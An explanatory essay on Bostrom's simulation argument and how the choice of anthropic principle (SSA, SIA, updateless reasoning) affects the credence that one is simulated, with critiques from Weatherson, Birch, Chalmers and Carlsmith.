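# The simulation argument and the choice of anthropic principle

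## Bostrom's argument and the principles for reasoning about who you are

The simulation argument concerns how many conscious people live inside computers and what that number should lead you to believe about yourself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2003 in the paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive to build vastly powerful computers, almost none of the survivors simulate people like their ancestors, or almost everybody with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that a person can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, though readers often take Bostrom to have argued for the last claim alone.

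If many people have experiences like yours, some in computers and some not, you need a rule for reasoning about which of them you are. How much the argument should raise your credence (your degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that you are simulated depends on that rule. Philosophers call beliefs about which person you are self-locating beliefs, and the rules for forming them anthropic principles. They disagree about which principle is right.

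### What a mature civilization could compute

Bostrom starts by assuming that consciousness does not need biological neurons and that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious too. He needs only a modest form of this assumption, that a program copying the workings of a human brain in fine detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would have experiences. Most people who reject the assumption will see no reason to go further. Barry Dainton is an exception. His 2002 paper, listed in *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's annotated guide to the debate, extends the reasoning to people who think computers cannot be conscious.

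Bostrom next estimated how much computation it would take to simulate all human mental history. He put the work of one human brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He multiplied this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and gave a rough total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (The product is nearer 10^34 to 10^37, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate every human thought so far in a tiny fraction of a second. Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" if it has such machines and most of the other technology known to be physically possible. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of a civilization's earlier history, or a variation of it, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.

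These figures cover only brains, not the world around them. Assuming that simulators would have to compute everything, Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that astrophysical limits make it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that they would need only enough detail to convince the people inside, and could fill in distant galaxies or microscopic structure when somebody looked. With the same computing power, they could also run far more partial simulations than complete ones, so most simulated people would live in partial ones. This answers Vazza's objection, but it requires software that can anticipate what billions of observers will notice and repair any inconsistency they find.

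### The formula and the three alternatives

Suppose that C civilizations reach our level of technology, and that on average H people live in each one before any posthuman stage. The number of original people, those who live at the bottom level of reality, is then C × H. Three more quantities fix the number of simulated people:

- f_P is the fraction of these civilizations that reach a posthuman stage.
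- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means to do so.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

If each simulation contains H people, the simulated people number f_P × f_I × N_I × C × H. Dividing by the total of simulated and original people, and cancelling C × H, gives the fraction who are simulated:

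f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Take pessimistic values for the two fractions. Only one civilization in a hundred survives, so f_P = 0.01, and only one survivor in a hundred takes an interest, so f_I = 0.01. Let each interested civilization run a million simulations. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim = 100/101, or about 99%. To bring the share of simulated people down to a half, the product has to fall to 1, which would require something like one survivor in a thousand and one interested survivor in a thousand. On Bostrom's computing estimates N_I could be far more than a million, and the fractions would have to be smaller still. So at least one of the following holds:

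1. f_P is close to 0: almost all civilizations at our level die out or stall before the posthuman stage.
2. f_I is close to 0: almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations in significant numbers.
3. f_sim is close to 1: almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

The second alternative holds only if lack of interest in running simulations is nearly universal. In his guide to the debate, Bostrom considers the suggestion that civilizations would abstain because simulations endanger whoever runs them. He answers that a tiny fraction of civilizations willing to take the risk, or a few individuals acting against their civilization's interests, could still produce most of the people like us.

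The counting also assumes a finite universe, since a ratio between two infinite populations has no definite value. For an infinite universe, Bostrom suggests taking the share of simulated people within a sphere as the sphere grows without limit.

### The 2011 correction

The formula contains a mistake that went unnoticed for years until Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported it in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations are, on average, as populous before their posthuman stage as civilizations in general.

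A hypothetical universe has two civilizations. One has a million people and dies out. The other has a thousand people before it becomes posthuman and runs 100 simulations of its own history. Half of the civilizations survive, all the survivors run simulations, and each runs 100, so the product in the formula is 50 and the predicted share of simulated people is 50/51, or 98%. A direct count gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 simulated people and 1,001,000 original ones, so the actual share is about 9%. With larger numbers of the same kind, all three alternatives can be false at once.

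Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, either of which is sufficient. One is to assume that the average population of civilizations that never run many simulations is not astronomically greater than that of civilizations that do. They use a factor of a million as an illustration. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before their posthuman stage, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion people each for the argument to fail. A steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many.

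The other repair uses what you know about your place in history. Suppose everyone in a history is ranked by how close their birth was to the making of the first 1 MHz processor, and your rank is one billion. At most one person in a history holds that rank, however long the history lasts, so a huge population that never ran a simulation now adds at most one person to the count. In the small example above, two original people, one in each civilization, and 100 simulated people hold rank 500. The simulated share at that rank is 100/102, which restores the earlier figure of 98%.

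Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found problems with the repairs too. The appendix to the 2011 paper proves its result from a different assumption than the one in the main text. If the factor of a million is used as the text states it, and "almost all" means 99%, the proof works only if a "significant number" of simulations means roughly a trillion. The planet-mass computer could run a trillion in about half a year, even at the highest estimate of the computing power required, so the argument survives. But the second alternative becomes easier to believe, since it now requires only that few civilizations run a trillion simulations each. Wehr also showed that the repair by historical position works only if people in your position are not vastly more common, on average, in the histories of civilizations that run few simulations or none.

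### From a share of people to a credence about yourself

So far the argument concerns the world and the numbers of people in it. Someone could be certain that 99% of people like us are simulated and still ask why that should make them 99% confident that they are simulated themselves. Bostrom answers with what he calls the bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing else you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. Brian Weatherson, an early critic, was willing to grant everything before this step but rejected the step itself.

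The first of Bostrom's three reasons for the principle is an analogy. If some percentage of the population carries a gene sequence with no visible effects, and you have never had your DNA tested, your credence that you carry the sequence should match that percentage. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers have different experiences, as long as you know of no difference that correlates with the sequence.

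Bostrom then appeals to bets. If almost everybody is simulated and everybody bets that they are, almost everybody wins. He uses the same reasoning against the suggestion that we might live before anyone has built a simulation. If everyone with experiences like ours assumed that, nearly all of them would be wrong.

A weakness of the betting argument is that a high success rate across a group does not by itself make a bet rational for any one member. Bostrom had examined this problem a year earlier in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book on anthropic reasoning. He imagined a hundred prisoners, 90 in cells painted blue on the outside and 10 in cells painted red. If they all bet that their own cell is blue, 90% win. If they instead followed a list that correctly matched each prisoner's name to a color, all of them would win. Bostrom answered that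 no prisoner could know which list was correct. He added that if all the prisoners hold the same credence that their own cell is blue, 90% is the only value that protects them as a group from a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

The remaining reason for the bland principle starts from the case where the simulated share is 100%. You can then deduce that you are simulated, so your credence must be 1. It would be odd for your credence to stay low as the share rises through 98%, 99% and 99.9%, then jump to 1 at 100%. This rules out ignoring the share altogether, but many other rules also make credence rise smoothly to 1, so the case for the bland principle depends mostly on the gene analogy.

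Given this principle, your credence that you are simulated depends on how you divide your credence among the three alternatives. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing it roughly evenly, which yields about one third. The even split reflects his judgment of how little anyone knows and doesn't follow from the formula. A reader convinced that civilizations like ours destroy themselves can accept every step of the argument and still put the probability of being simulated near zero. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, by Harris, cites a lower value of about 20% from Bostrom in 2005, and he now speaks only of a "substantial probability", partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has.

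Bostrom regards the bland principle as much weaker than the premise of the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* introduces the argument with a hundred numbered cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, each cubicle holds one person; if it lands tails, only the first ten do. You find yourself in number 7. If the coin fell tails, everyone has a number from 1 to 10, but if it fell heads, only a tenth of the people do, so your credence in tails should rise from 50% to about 91%.

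The argument then replaces cubicle numbers with birth order. Suppose humanity will total either 200 billion people, because it dies out soon, or 200 trillion, and you start with a 5% credence in the smaller total. You are roughly the 60 billionth human born. A random human is a thousand times more likely to be that early in the birth order if the total is 200 billion, so your credence in early extinction should rise to about 98%.

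The doomsday argument requires you to treat yourself as a random draw from all humans who will ever live, even though you know which century you live in. The bland principle applies only when you have no information about which group you belong to. A person can therefore reject the doomsday argument and keep the simulation argument, as Peter Lewis does in a paper listed in Bostrom's guide.

### Three ways to reason about who you are

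The bland principle applies once the simulated share is given. It doesn't settle whether your own existence, or your position among other people, is evidence about that share. You need a more general rule for that, and one example is enough to separate the main candidates. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in a closed room. On tails it creates a thousand people, each in a room that looks the same from inside. You wake up in such a room knowing all this. What should your credence in heads be?

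The self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom set out in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class, which here is the people in the rooms. Whichever way the coin fell, everyone in that class woke up in a room like yours, so you have learned nothing about the coin and your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

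Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, including those who would have existed had the coin fallen the other way. One possible person exists if the coin lands heads and a thousand others if it lands tails. Because the coin is fair, each has equal weight, so your credence in heads is 1/1,001. Bostrom stated SIA as a premise to add to SSA. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) uses the standalone form given here and notes that it matches Bostrom's two assumptions combined.

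Suppose the rooms are numbered, with the lone person on heads in room 1, and you learn that you are in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of only 1/1,000 if it landed tails. Under SSA, your credence in heads therefore rises from 1/2 to 1,000/1,001, which is the doomsday argument with different numbers. Under SIA, it rises from 1/1,001 to 1/2. The doomsday argument fails under SIA because the initial shift toward the larger population cancels the later shift away from it.

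For each possible world, let n be the number of people in it who, for all you know, could be you, and let r be the number of observers in it who belong to your reference class. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) multiplies the world's prior probability by n/r, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies it by n. Under both rules, you then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The quantity r is a lasting difficulty for SSA. Suppose that on heads the machine also puts something else in each of the other 999 rooms. If these things are rocks, your credence in heads is still 1/2, but if they are observers who belong in your reference class, and you know you are not one of them, it falls to 1/1,001. *Anthropic Bias* lists chimpanzees, Neanderthals, posthumans and superintelligent computers among the cases where membership in the reference class is uncertain. SIA avoids this question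 because it does not use r, but it has the awkward result that merely waking up makes you 99.9% sure that a fair coin landed tails.

The updateless approach is to follow the policy that was best before you learned who or where you are, without settling what your credence should be. Armstrong develops a version for these problems that uses only the coin's ordinary probability, what the people involved care about, and the fact that identical people in identical rooms will make the same choice. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* similarly advises you to think of yourself as all your copies at once.

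Suppose that everyone who wakes up can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. On heads, one person loses the price of the ticket, and on tails, a thousand people each gain a dollar minus the price. If the goal is to maximize the expected total winnings, buying is the better policy at any price below about 99.9 cents, which is also the limit for a person using SIA who considers only her own ticket. If the goal is to maximize the expected average winnings per person, the limit is 50 cents, the same as for a person using SSA.

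## Whether a high share of simulated people means that you are probably simulated

If you know that more than 90% of the people with experiences like yours are simulated, then by Bostrom's bland indifference principle, your credence that you are simulated should be above 0.9. Weatherson noted in *Are You a Sim?* (2003) that the main reason to believe this principle is that it looks like an instance of the general rule that if a fraction x of people have some property, your credence that you have it should be x. He looked for a version of the rule that is both true and strong enough to yield Bostrom's principle, but did not find one.

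### Four readings of the general rule

If the rule applies to every property and to the credences you hold now, it is false, because you can know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that you do.

A natural restriction is to properties that you don't know whether you have. Weatherson's counterexample concerns Rat, a perfectly rational person who knows that over 90% of people like her are simulated. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in a chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows that she has C and is nearly certain that nobody else does. Weatherson then defines a "suman" as anyone who is either an original person with C or a simulated person without C. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't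 know whether she is a suman, and the restricted rule applies to both properties. It leads her into trouble as follows:

1. More than 90% of people are simulated, so her credence that she is simulated must be above 0.9.
2. Hardly anyone has C, so nearly all simulated people are sumans and hardly any original people are. The share of sumans is therefore about the same as the share of simulated people, and her credence that she is a suman must be above 0.85.
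3. These two credences overlap by at least 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75, so her credence that she is both simulated and a suman must be above 0.75.
4. By definition, a simulated suman lacks C. Her credence that she has C must therefore be below 0.25, although she knows that she has it.

An obvious repair, a purely formal ban on "suman", would also exclude "simulated", and Bostrom's principle would no longer follow. The ban would exclude "suman" because Rat knows something relevant to it, namely that if she is a suman, she is an original one. But she also knows that if she is simulated, she is a simulated person with C.

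The last possibility is that the rule governs prior credences, the ones Rat should have before she learns anything particular about herself. Weatherson found this version reasonable. But to derive her present credence from it, Bostrom must also assume that everything Rat has learned since is probabilistically independent of whether she is simulated. Weatherson's main point is that we have no good reason to believe this.

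### Evidence that only an original person could have

Externalists about evidence can reject the premise. They hold that your evidence depends partly on the world around you, so two people with identical experiences can have different evidence. For example, someone who sees a dagger has evidence unavailable to someone who hallucinates one. Likewise, an original person who sees a table may have evidence that no simulated person has. A simulated person might not notice that this evidence is missing, because people do not always know exactly what their evidence is. Weatherson also gave a version based on W. V. O. Quine's view that evidence consists of the stimulation of the senses. If Rat's evidence includes the stimulation of her eyes, she can't be simulated, because a simulated person has no eyes.

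Weatherson's other doubts do not depend on externalism. One is that two facts can each be independent of a hypothesis and still bear on it together. If two fair coins are tossed, learning one result does not change the probability that they match, but learning both settles whether they do. He also suspected a simple fallacy, which is to treat having no reason to think that C is likelier for original people than for simulated ones as a reason to think that it is equally likely for both. Someone who made this mistake could just as easily "show" that C has no bearing on being a suman.

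Weatherson argued that it is permissible to give a hypothesis high credence if there is no good reason not to. Rat may therefore be very confident that she is original, even while knowing that most people like her are simulated, but his argument does not require her to be.

In *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Weatherson* (2005), Bostrom answered that his principle gives a conditional credence, which a person must combine with whatever else she knows. This answer succeeds against every version of the rule that applies directly to Rat's present credences, since Bostrom needs none of them. It also makes a special ban on "suman" unnecessary, because once Rat takes into account that she has C, being a suman is equivalent to being original, and her credence in it should drop from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

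That calculation still treats C as neutral about whether she is simulated. There is a reason to do so for ancestor-simulations, since a simulation that closely follows a period of history will contain baseball, vodka and stubbed toes about as often as that history did. This reason is weaker for simulations that were never meant to resemble anyone's past, and no comparable fact makes C neutral about whether she is a suman.

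Bostrom also pointed out that near-independence is enough. If 999 in 1,000 people are simulated, and experiences like yours are ten times as common among original people as among simulated ones, the odds that you are simulated fall from 999:1 to 999:10, which still leaves a credence of 99%. Small, unnoticed correlations therefore barely weaken the argument. Externalism weakens it more, because an externalist can claim to have evidence that no simulated person has.

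Bostrom argued against externalism with the case of a hall of mirrors. A visitor who knows that almost everything she seems to see there is a reflection should not be confident that she is looking at the thing itself, even if she happens to be. Weatherson had argued in the blog post *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004) that if 99.999% of conscious beings felt cold, a person who felt warm would have no reason to doubt that she did. He added that someone who can't tell two situations apart while in one of them may be able to while in the other. For example, after four martinis you can't tell that you are less steady than you were after two, but after two you may still be able to tell that you can manage the stairs.

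Bostrom's hall of mirrors is closer to the simulation case than the example of feeling cold is, because simulated people seem to themselves to see physical tables, while people who feel cold do not seem to themselves to feel warm. It shows that an externalist must hold both that her evidence differs from that of deceived people and that knowing how many people are deceived does not undermine what she learns by looking. Some externalists will accept both, so the hall of mirrors weakens Weatherson's objection without refuting it. Weatherson also conceded that his answer depends on his actually being original, and that "all bets are off" if he is not.

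### Identical experiences and similar ones

In the same post Weatherson considered a narrower principle, which requires you to give equal credence only to being each of the people whose experiences you could not tell apart from your own. Experiences vary so much that probably nobody else has exactly his. If so, and if he is not simulated, then nobody with his experiences is simulated, and the number of simulated people with other experiences doesn't matter.

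Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), defended the narrow principle with a story. Dr. Evil is on his moon base, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a truthful message. It says that its senders have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and that they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. The principle applies only to people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it does not require you to take seriously every brain in a vat that might have existed, which Elga called absurd.

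Elga's argument for exact equality uses a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man named Al whichever way the coin lands. On waking, he doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al or the duplicate. His credence in heads should be 10%, and it should stay the same if he learns that he is Al. Elga argued that it should also be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

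To support this step, Elga changed the case so that the researchers wake only Al on heads and only the duplicate on tails. Someone was certain to wake with these experiences, so whoever wakes learns nothing about the coin. "Tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" must therefore each be nine times as probable as "heads and Al", which makes them equally probable, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" and "heads and duplicate" get 5% each, so the total probability of being Al is 50%.

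An opponent can object to the case where only one man wakes. If that man may trust his memories of being Al even a little, he should be slightly more than 10% confident of heads. Elga credited this objection to Jim Pryor but rejected it, because the man knew in advance that someone would wake with those memories however the coin landed. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objected that the principle assumes that people with the same experiences have the same evidence. He also showed that it fails for infinitely many duplicates, because equal credence then means zero for each of them, although you are certain to be one of them. The infinite case adds little to Bostrom's difficulties, because his counting already assumes a finite universe.

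Even if Elga was right, his principle doesn't establish Bostrom's conclusion. It applies to a story that Elga took from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all receiving a program labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of the brains have experiences exactly like his own, he should be confident that he is a brain in a vat. But the makers of ancestor-simulations would have to guess what most rooms, conversations and personalities were like, so few simulated people, if any, would have exactly your experiences. Bostrom's principle covers everyone with human-type experiences, and this step from identical experiences to merely similar ones is disputed. Bostrom's gene analogy shows that you may ignore differences that have nothing to do with the property in question, but his critics doubt that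 the differences between original and simulated people are of this kind.

### Trusting physics but not your own hands

The philosopher Jonathan Birch noticed that Bostrom's argument treats different parts of our evidence very differently. It uses physics to estimate what future computers could do, and then assumes that you have no evidence about whether you have a physical body. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, set out three claims that can't all be true:

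- Good evidence: science supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- Impoverished evidence: your evidence supports no claim that bears on whether you are simulated, such as the claim that you have two physical hands.
- Parity of evidence: you are at least as well placed to know about your own body as about the limits of computation.

If Bostrom gives up the assumption of impoverished evidence, you no longer have to match your credence to the share of simulated people. If he gives up good evidence, he loses the support for his three alternatives. He could fall back on a list of four, on which either you are simulated or one of the original three holds, because your evidence about computing is sound if you are not simulated. Birch replied that this longer list no longer determines a credence. In his altered version of the gene analogy, you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence,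 but only non-carriers are reliably told the true figure. It is far from obvious that your credence that you carry it should be at least 60%.

The remaining option is to reject parity. A defender might say that simulated people can at least discover a minimum for the real limits, because a simulated computer can't be more powerful than the machine that runs it. Birch answered that simulators could make powerful computers seem possible without simulating one, just by giving an observer the right experiences. Elga's duplicates offer a better model, since they can doubt who they are without doubting what the world is like, because their experiences match in every respect. If you knew that the brain in the vat saw bananas in a different color, doubt about whether you were the brain would become doubt about the color of bananas. Birch saw no reason to think that simulators would give the people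 they create an accurate picture of physics.

Critics defended the list of four alternatives with a short proof. The claim "if I am original, a fraction x of people are simulated" is true in only two situations. In one, the fraction is x, and by the bland principle your credence that you are simulated is x. In the other, the fraction is something else and you are simulated, so your credence is 1. Your overall credence is an average of x and 1, so it is at least x. Birch answered that the proof leaves out part of the evidence. In the first situation your evidence about the fraction is accurate, which is more likely if you are original, so your credence there could be lower than x.

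Birch's answer is sound, but it may change the result less than it seems to. Suppose that 99 people in 100 are simulated, and that only a tenth of the simulated people have accurate evidence about computing. Among people with accurate evidence, simulated ones still outnumber original ones by 9.9 to 1, which gives a credence of 91% that you are simulated. This credence would fall to a half only if simulators misled about 99% of the people they create, or an even larger share if simulated people were more numerous. Ancestor-simulations, which imitate their makers' own past, seem unlikely to mislead so many people. However, the example assumes that original and simulated people with accurate beliefs about computing are otherwise in the same position, which an externalist would deny.

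### Chalmers and the sim blockers

David Chalmers gives a shorter version of the argument in his book *Reality+* (2022). He argues that either something prevents simulated people like us from outnumbering original ones, or we are probably simulated. He calls anything that would prevent this a "sim blocker". Bostrom's first two alternatives are sim blockers, and Chalmers adds others, such as the possibility that simulated people can't be conscious or that simulating them takes too much computing power. Because this last sim blocker covers the possibility that Bostrom's computing estimates are wrong, Chalmers's version depends less on them.

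Chalmers put the probability that we are simulated at "at least 25 percent or so". Schwitzgebel (2024), who quotes this figure in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts the probability between 0.1% and 1%. They differ over how likely the sim blockers are as well as over the argument itself. Chalmers has said that scientists would have a motive to run such simulations, because simulating universes with different laws would help them understand what kinds of universe are possible, although ethics, expense or lack of interest could outweigh that motive.

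Chalmers answers the worry about misleading evidence in the online appendices to *Reality+*. He argues that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are simulated, and that if it isn't, the original argument applies and we are probably simulated anyway. His first claim needs more support, because unsimulated people could also be badly wrong about what computers can do if their physics is mistaken, and such a mistake might hide a sim blocker.

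Chalmers also disputes the idea that simulated people are deceived. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he restates three theses from the book: if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real; we can't know that we are not in a simulation; and we can live a good life in one. On this view, a simulated table is a real table made of digital processes, and a simulated person who thinks there is a table in front of her is right. Most of her other everyday beliefs are also true.

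Chalmers's view removes some of the support for Weatherson's externalism. Weatherson held that only original people can see tables. If simulated people can too, seeing a table is not evidence that you are original. An externalist could still say that an original person sees a table that is not digital, but it is harder to believe that a glance at a table reveals what it ultimately consists of. Bostrom needs all your evidence to be independent of whether you are simulated, and Chalmers's view does not establish that. It also does not answer Birch's objection, because a simulated person could be right about tables and wrong about the machines outside the simulation.

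Schwitzgebel doubts that we could rely on even our everyday beliefs if we were simulated. A simulation might contain only one city, or it might have started ten years ago with false memories. Chalmers points out that large simulations may hold most simulated people even if small ones are more common. If there were a million simulations of one person each and a single simulation of a billion people, you would be a thousand times as likely to be in the large one. Schwitzgebel accepts the arithmetic but thinks the resources that large simulations require could make them so rare that most simulated people are in small ones. Our own simulations of the whole planet, such as climate models, do not model individual people.

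### Finding yourself on the map

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, distinguishes two types of simulation argument. Type 1 arguments, including Bostrom's, rely on empirical claims about the computing power of advanced civilizations. Type 2 arguments don't use those claims and address only what you should believe if most people with experiences broadly like yours are simulated, for whatever reason. Their first premise is that if all you knew was that you had 21st-century experiences and that most people with such experiences were simulated, you should think that you were probably simulated. Their second is that the rest of your evidence should not change that conclusion.

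In an earlier, informal version of that work, Carlsmith drew the distinction slightly differently and explained what goes wrong with Type 1. He imagines drawing a map of the world, starting with himself in a room with particular books on the shelf. He adds his city, the Earth, its past and its future, which contains many ancestor-simulations. Someone making a Type 1 argument would then tell him that he doesn't know where he is on the map and is probably in one of the simulations. But future historians will have lost all record of his bookshelf, so no simulated person on the map sees those books. Carlsmith does see them, so he can tell where he is on the map.

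Carlsmith doesn't think the bookshelf argument is a good reason to be confident that you are original. In another of his cases, a scientist in a white room is about to press a button that will create nine simulated people with exactly her current experiences. She should suspect that she is already one of the nine. Suppose the scanner has a small flaw and can't copy the random specks of light in her visual field. If the bookshelf argument were good, she could point to one of those specks and be sure that she was original. But if she then found a note from a student who had repaired the scanner, she would have to give up that confidence. It is hard to believe that such a trivial flaw could make so much difference to how confident she should be that she is original.

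He solves this by going back to the credences you should have had before you saw anything. Consider a world with one original 21st century and one simulated version of it, each with the same number of people. Someone in this world will see a certain bookshelf. Nothing about the books makes them more likely to appear in the original history than in the simulated one, so the two possibilities deserve equal prior weight. Both possibilities include exactly what you now see, so seeing it gives you no reason to favor either.

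If there are nine simulated histories and one original, the bookshelf is equally likely to be in any of the ten. Your credence that the world contains these nine simulations and that you are original therefore can't exceed 10%. If you put it at 5%, you have to give at least 45% to being in one of the nine. The other 50% can go to worlds without the simulations, so the argument does not by itself show that you are simulated. With a million simulated histories, the 10% limit falls to about one in a million.

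This supplies the reason Weatherson found missing. The bookshelf, like Rat's stubbed toe, is neutral evidence because it was equally likely to turn up in any of the histories. The same reasoning explains why you might trust your picture of the world as a whole while doubting your place in it. Birch thought Bostrom had to combine the two without justification. However, the ten possibilities contain the same evidence only if evidence consists of how things seem to you, so an externalist, who rejects that view of evidence, can still refuse to treat them alike.

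It is also hard to decide which worlds are similar enough to deserve equal weight. Carlsmith thinks that the same reasoning applies even if humanity is certain to simulate only squid-people with tentacles. You could tell from your arms that you were not one of those simulations, but you would still have to consider worlds in which another species simulates humans and misleads them into expecting to simulate squid-people. The more loosely you describe the structure these worlds share, the less obvious it is that they deserve equal weight.

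Spreading your credence evenly over the possibilities can give different probabilities depending on how you describe them. In a standard puzzle, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if you spread your credence evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes. Carlsmith relies on judgment to choose among such descriptions. He also resists an argument by Teruji Thomas, who starts from similar premises and concludes that we are almost certainly simulated.

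In the bookshelf example, all ten possibilities contain the same number of people, so SSA and SIA give the same result for them. A world without simulations contains far fewer people, and weighting the ten possibilities equally does not determine how much credence to give that smaller world.

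## How SSA and SIA change the probability that you are simulated

A made-up example shows how much the probability that you are simulated depends on your credence in the smaller world. In world E, humanity has one original history and dies out without running any simulations. World S contains the same history and 999 simulated ones, each with as many people as the original. Before you take your own existence into account, you consider E and S equally likely. If you knew you were in S, your credence that you are simulated would be 999/1,000 under the bland indifference principle, but the principle does not determine how likely S is.

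Suppose you use SSA, and your reference class is everyone with human-type experiences. In either world, everyone in the class could be you, so your existence favors neither world. The probability of S stays at 1/2, and your credence that you are simulated is 1/2 × 999/1,000 = 0.4995. Under SIA, the probability of S rises to 1,000/1,001 because S contains a thousand times as many people who could be you. Your credence that you are simulated is then 999/1,001, or about 0.998.

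A wider reference class changes the result under SSA. Suppose that S also contains as many posthumans as there are people in 9,000 histories, and that the class includes them. You know that you are not a posthuman, so only a tenth of the class in S could be you, whereas everyone in E could be. The probability of S therefore falls from 1/2 to 0.1/(1 + 0.1) = 1/11, and your credence that you are simulated falls to about 0.09.

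Adding a third world, P, makes the example match Bostrom's three alternatives. In P, humanity survives and the same number of posthumans live, but nobody runs simulations. If each world has a prior probability of 1/3, the results are as follows.

| Rule | E: extinction | P: survival without simulations | S: simulations | You are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, human-type observers only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
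| SSA, posthumans included | 90.9% | 0.01% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| SIA | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The first row gives the same one third that Bostrom reached in 2003 by dividing his credence evenly. In the second row, extinction becomes the most likely alternative, by the same reasoning as in the doomsday argument. P becomes the least likely because nearly everyone who ever lives there is posthuman and you are not. S loses less probability because its simulations add people like you. If simulated people outnumbered posthumans by a hundred to one, S would be about as probable as E. A person who uses SSA therefore has to estimate how many posthumans there will be, and decide whether to include them in her reference class, before she can say how likely she is to be simulated.

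### SIA and the Great Filter

Before anyone applied SIA to simulations in this way, it seemed to predict that civilizations like ours fail. In 1998 Robin Hanson argued that, since we see no alien civilizations, something must almost always stop a star from producing one that spreads through space. He called whatever stops them the Great Filter. It could come early, if life rarely begins, or late, if civilizations at our level nearly always destroy themselves. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA favors a late filter. SIA favors worlds with more people in our position, and there are more of them if life reaches our stage easily. But if many civilizations reach our stage and we still see none, almost all of them must fail afterward.

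*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post by Xu based on interviews with Carl Shulman, shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization like ours, multiplied by the chance that such a civilization expands between galaxies, is about one in 10 billion. The first chance could be anything from one in 10 billion to 1, and you start by treating every power of ten in that range as equally likely. SIA then makes each value ten times as probable as the next lower one, so nearly all your credence ends up on worlds where civilizations like ours are common and hardly any expand.

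Xu objects that this argument assumes that people in our apparent position live only on young planets. An intergalactic civilization could simulate far more of them. In Xu's illustration, such a civilization produces a trillion times as many per galaxy as a world with a late filter would contain, so SIA favors expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. The number of simulated people is greatest if expanding civilizations take over nearly all the resources in the universe, which requires about one such civilization in each region that a civilization could reach. A filter that stopped almost every civilization would leave resources unused. SIA therefore implies that we live in a simulation run by an intergalactic civilization, and it provides little evidence about how often unsimulated civilizations fail.

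On these numbers, Bostrom's first two alternatives would need prior odds of a trillion to one in their favor to end up as probable as the third. The hypothesis that simulated people can't be conscious would need similar prior odds, because if it is false, there may be trillions upon trillions of people like us. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA and prefer approaches closer to Armstrong's. They claim only that people who accept what SIA implies about the Great Filter can't consistently ignore what it implies about simulations.

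### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom rejects SIA, and his best-known argument against it is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. In this case, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, equally supported by their evidence. The first theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. A simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times as likely as the first. In Xu's example, the same philosopher could conclude that simulated brains are conscious without having studied brains or computers.

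Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, agrees that this is a bad result but argues that SSA has one like it. Suppose both theories put the Earth at the center of a finite universe and differ only in how many people live elsewhere. Those people know they are not at the center, so none of them could be us. A person using SIA ignores them and waits for the experiment. A person using SSA who includes them in the reference class becomes almost certain the universe is the one with fewer people.

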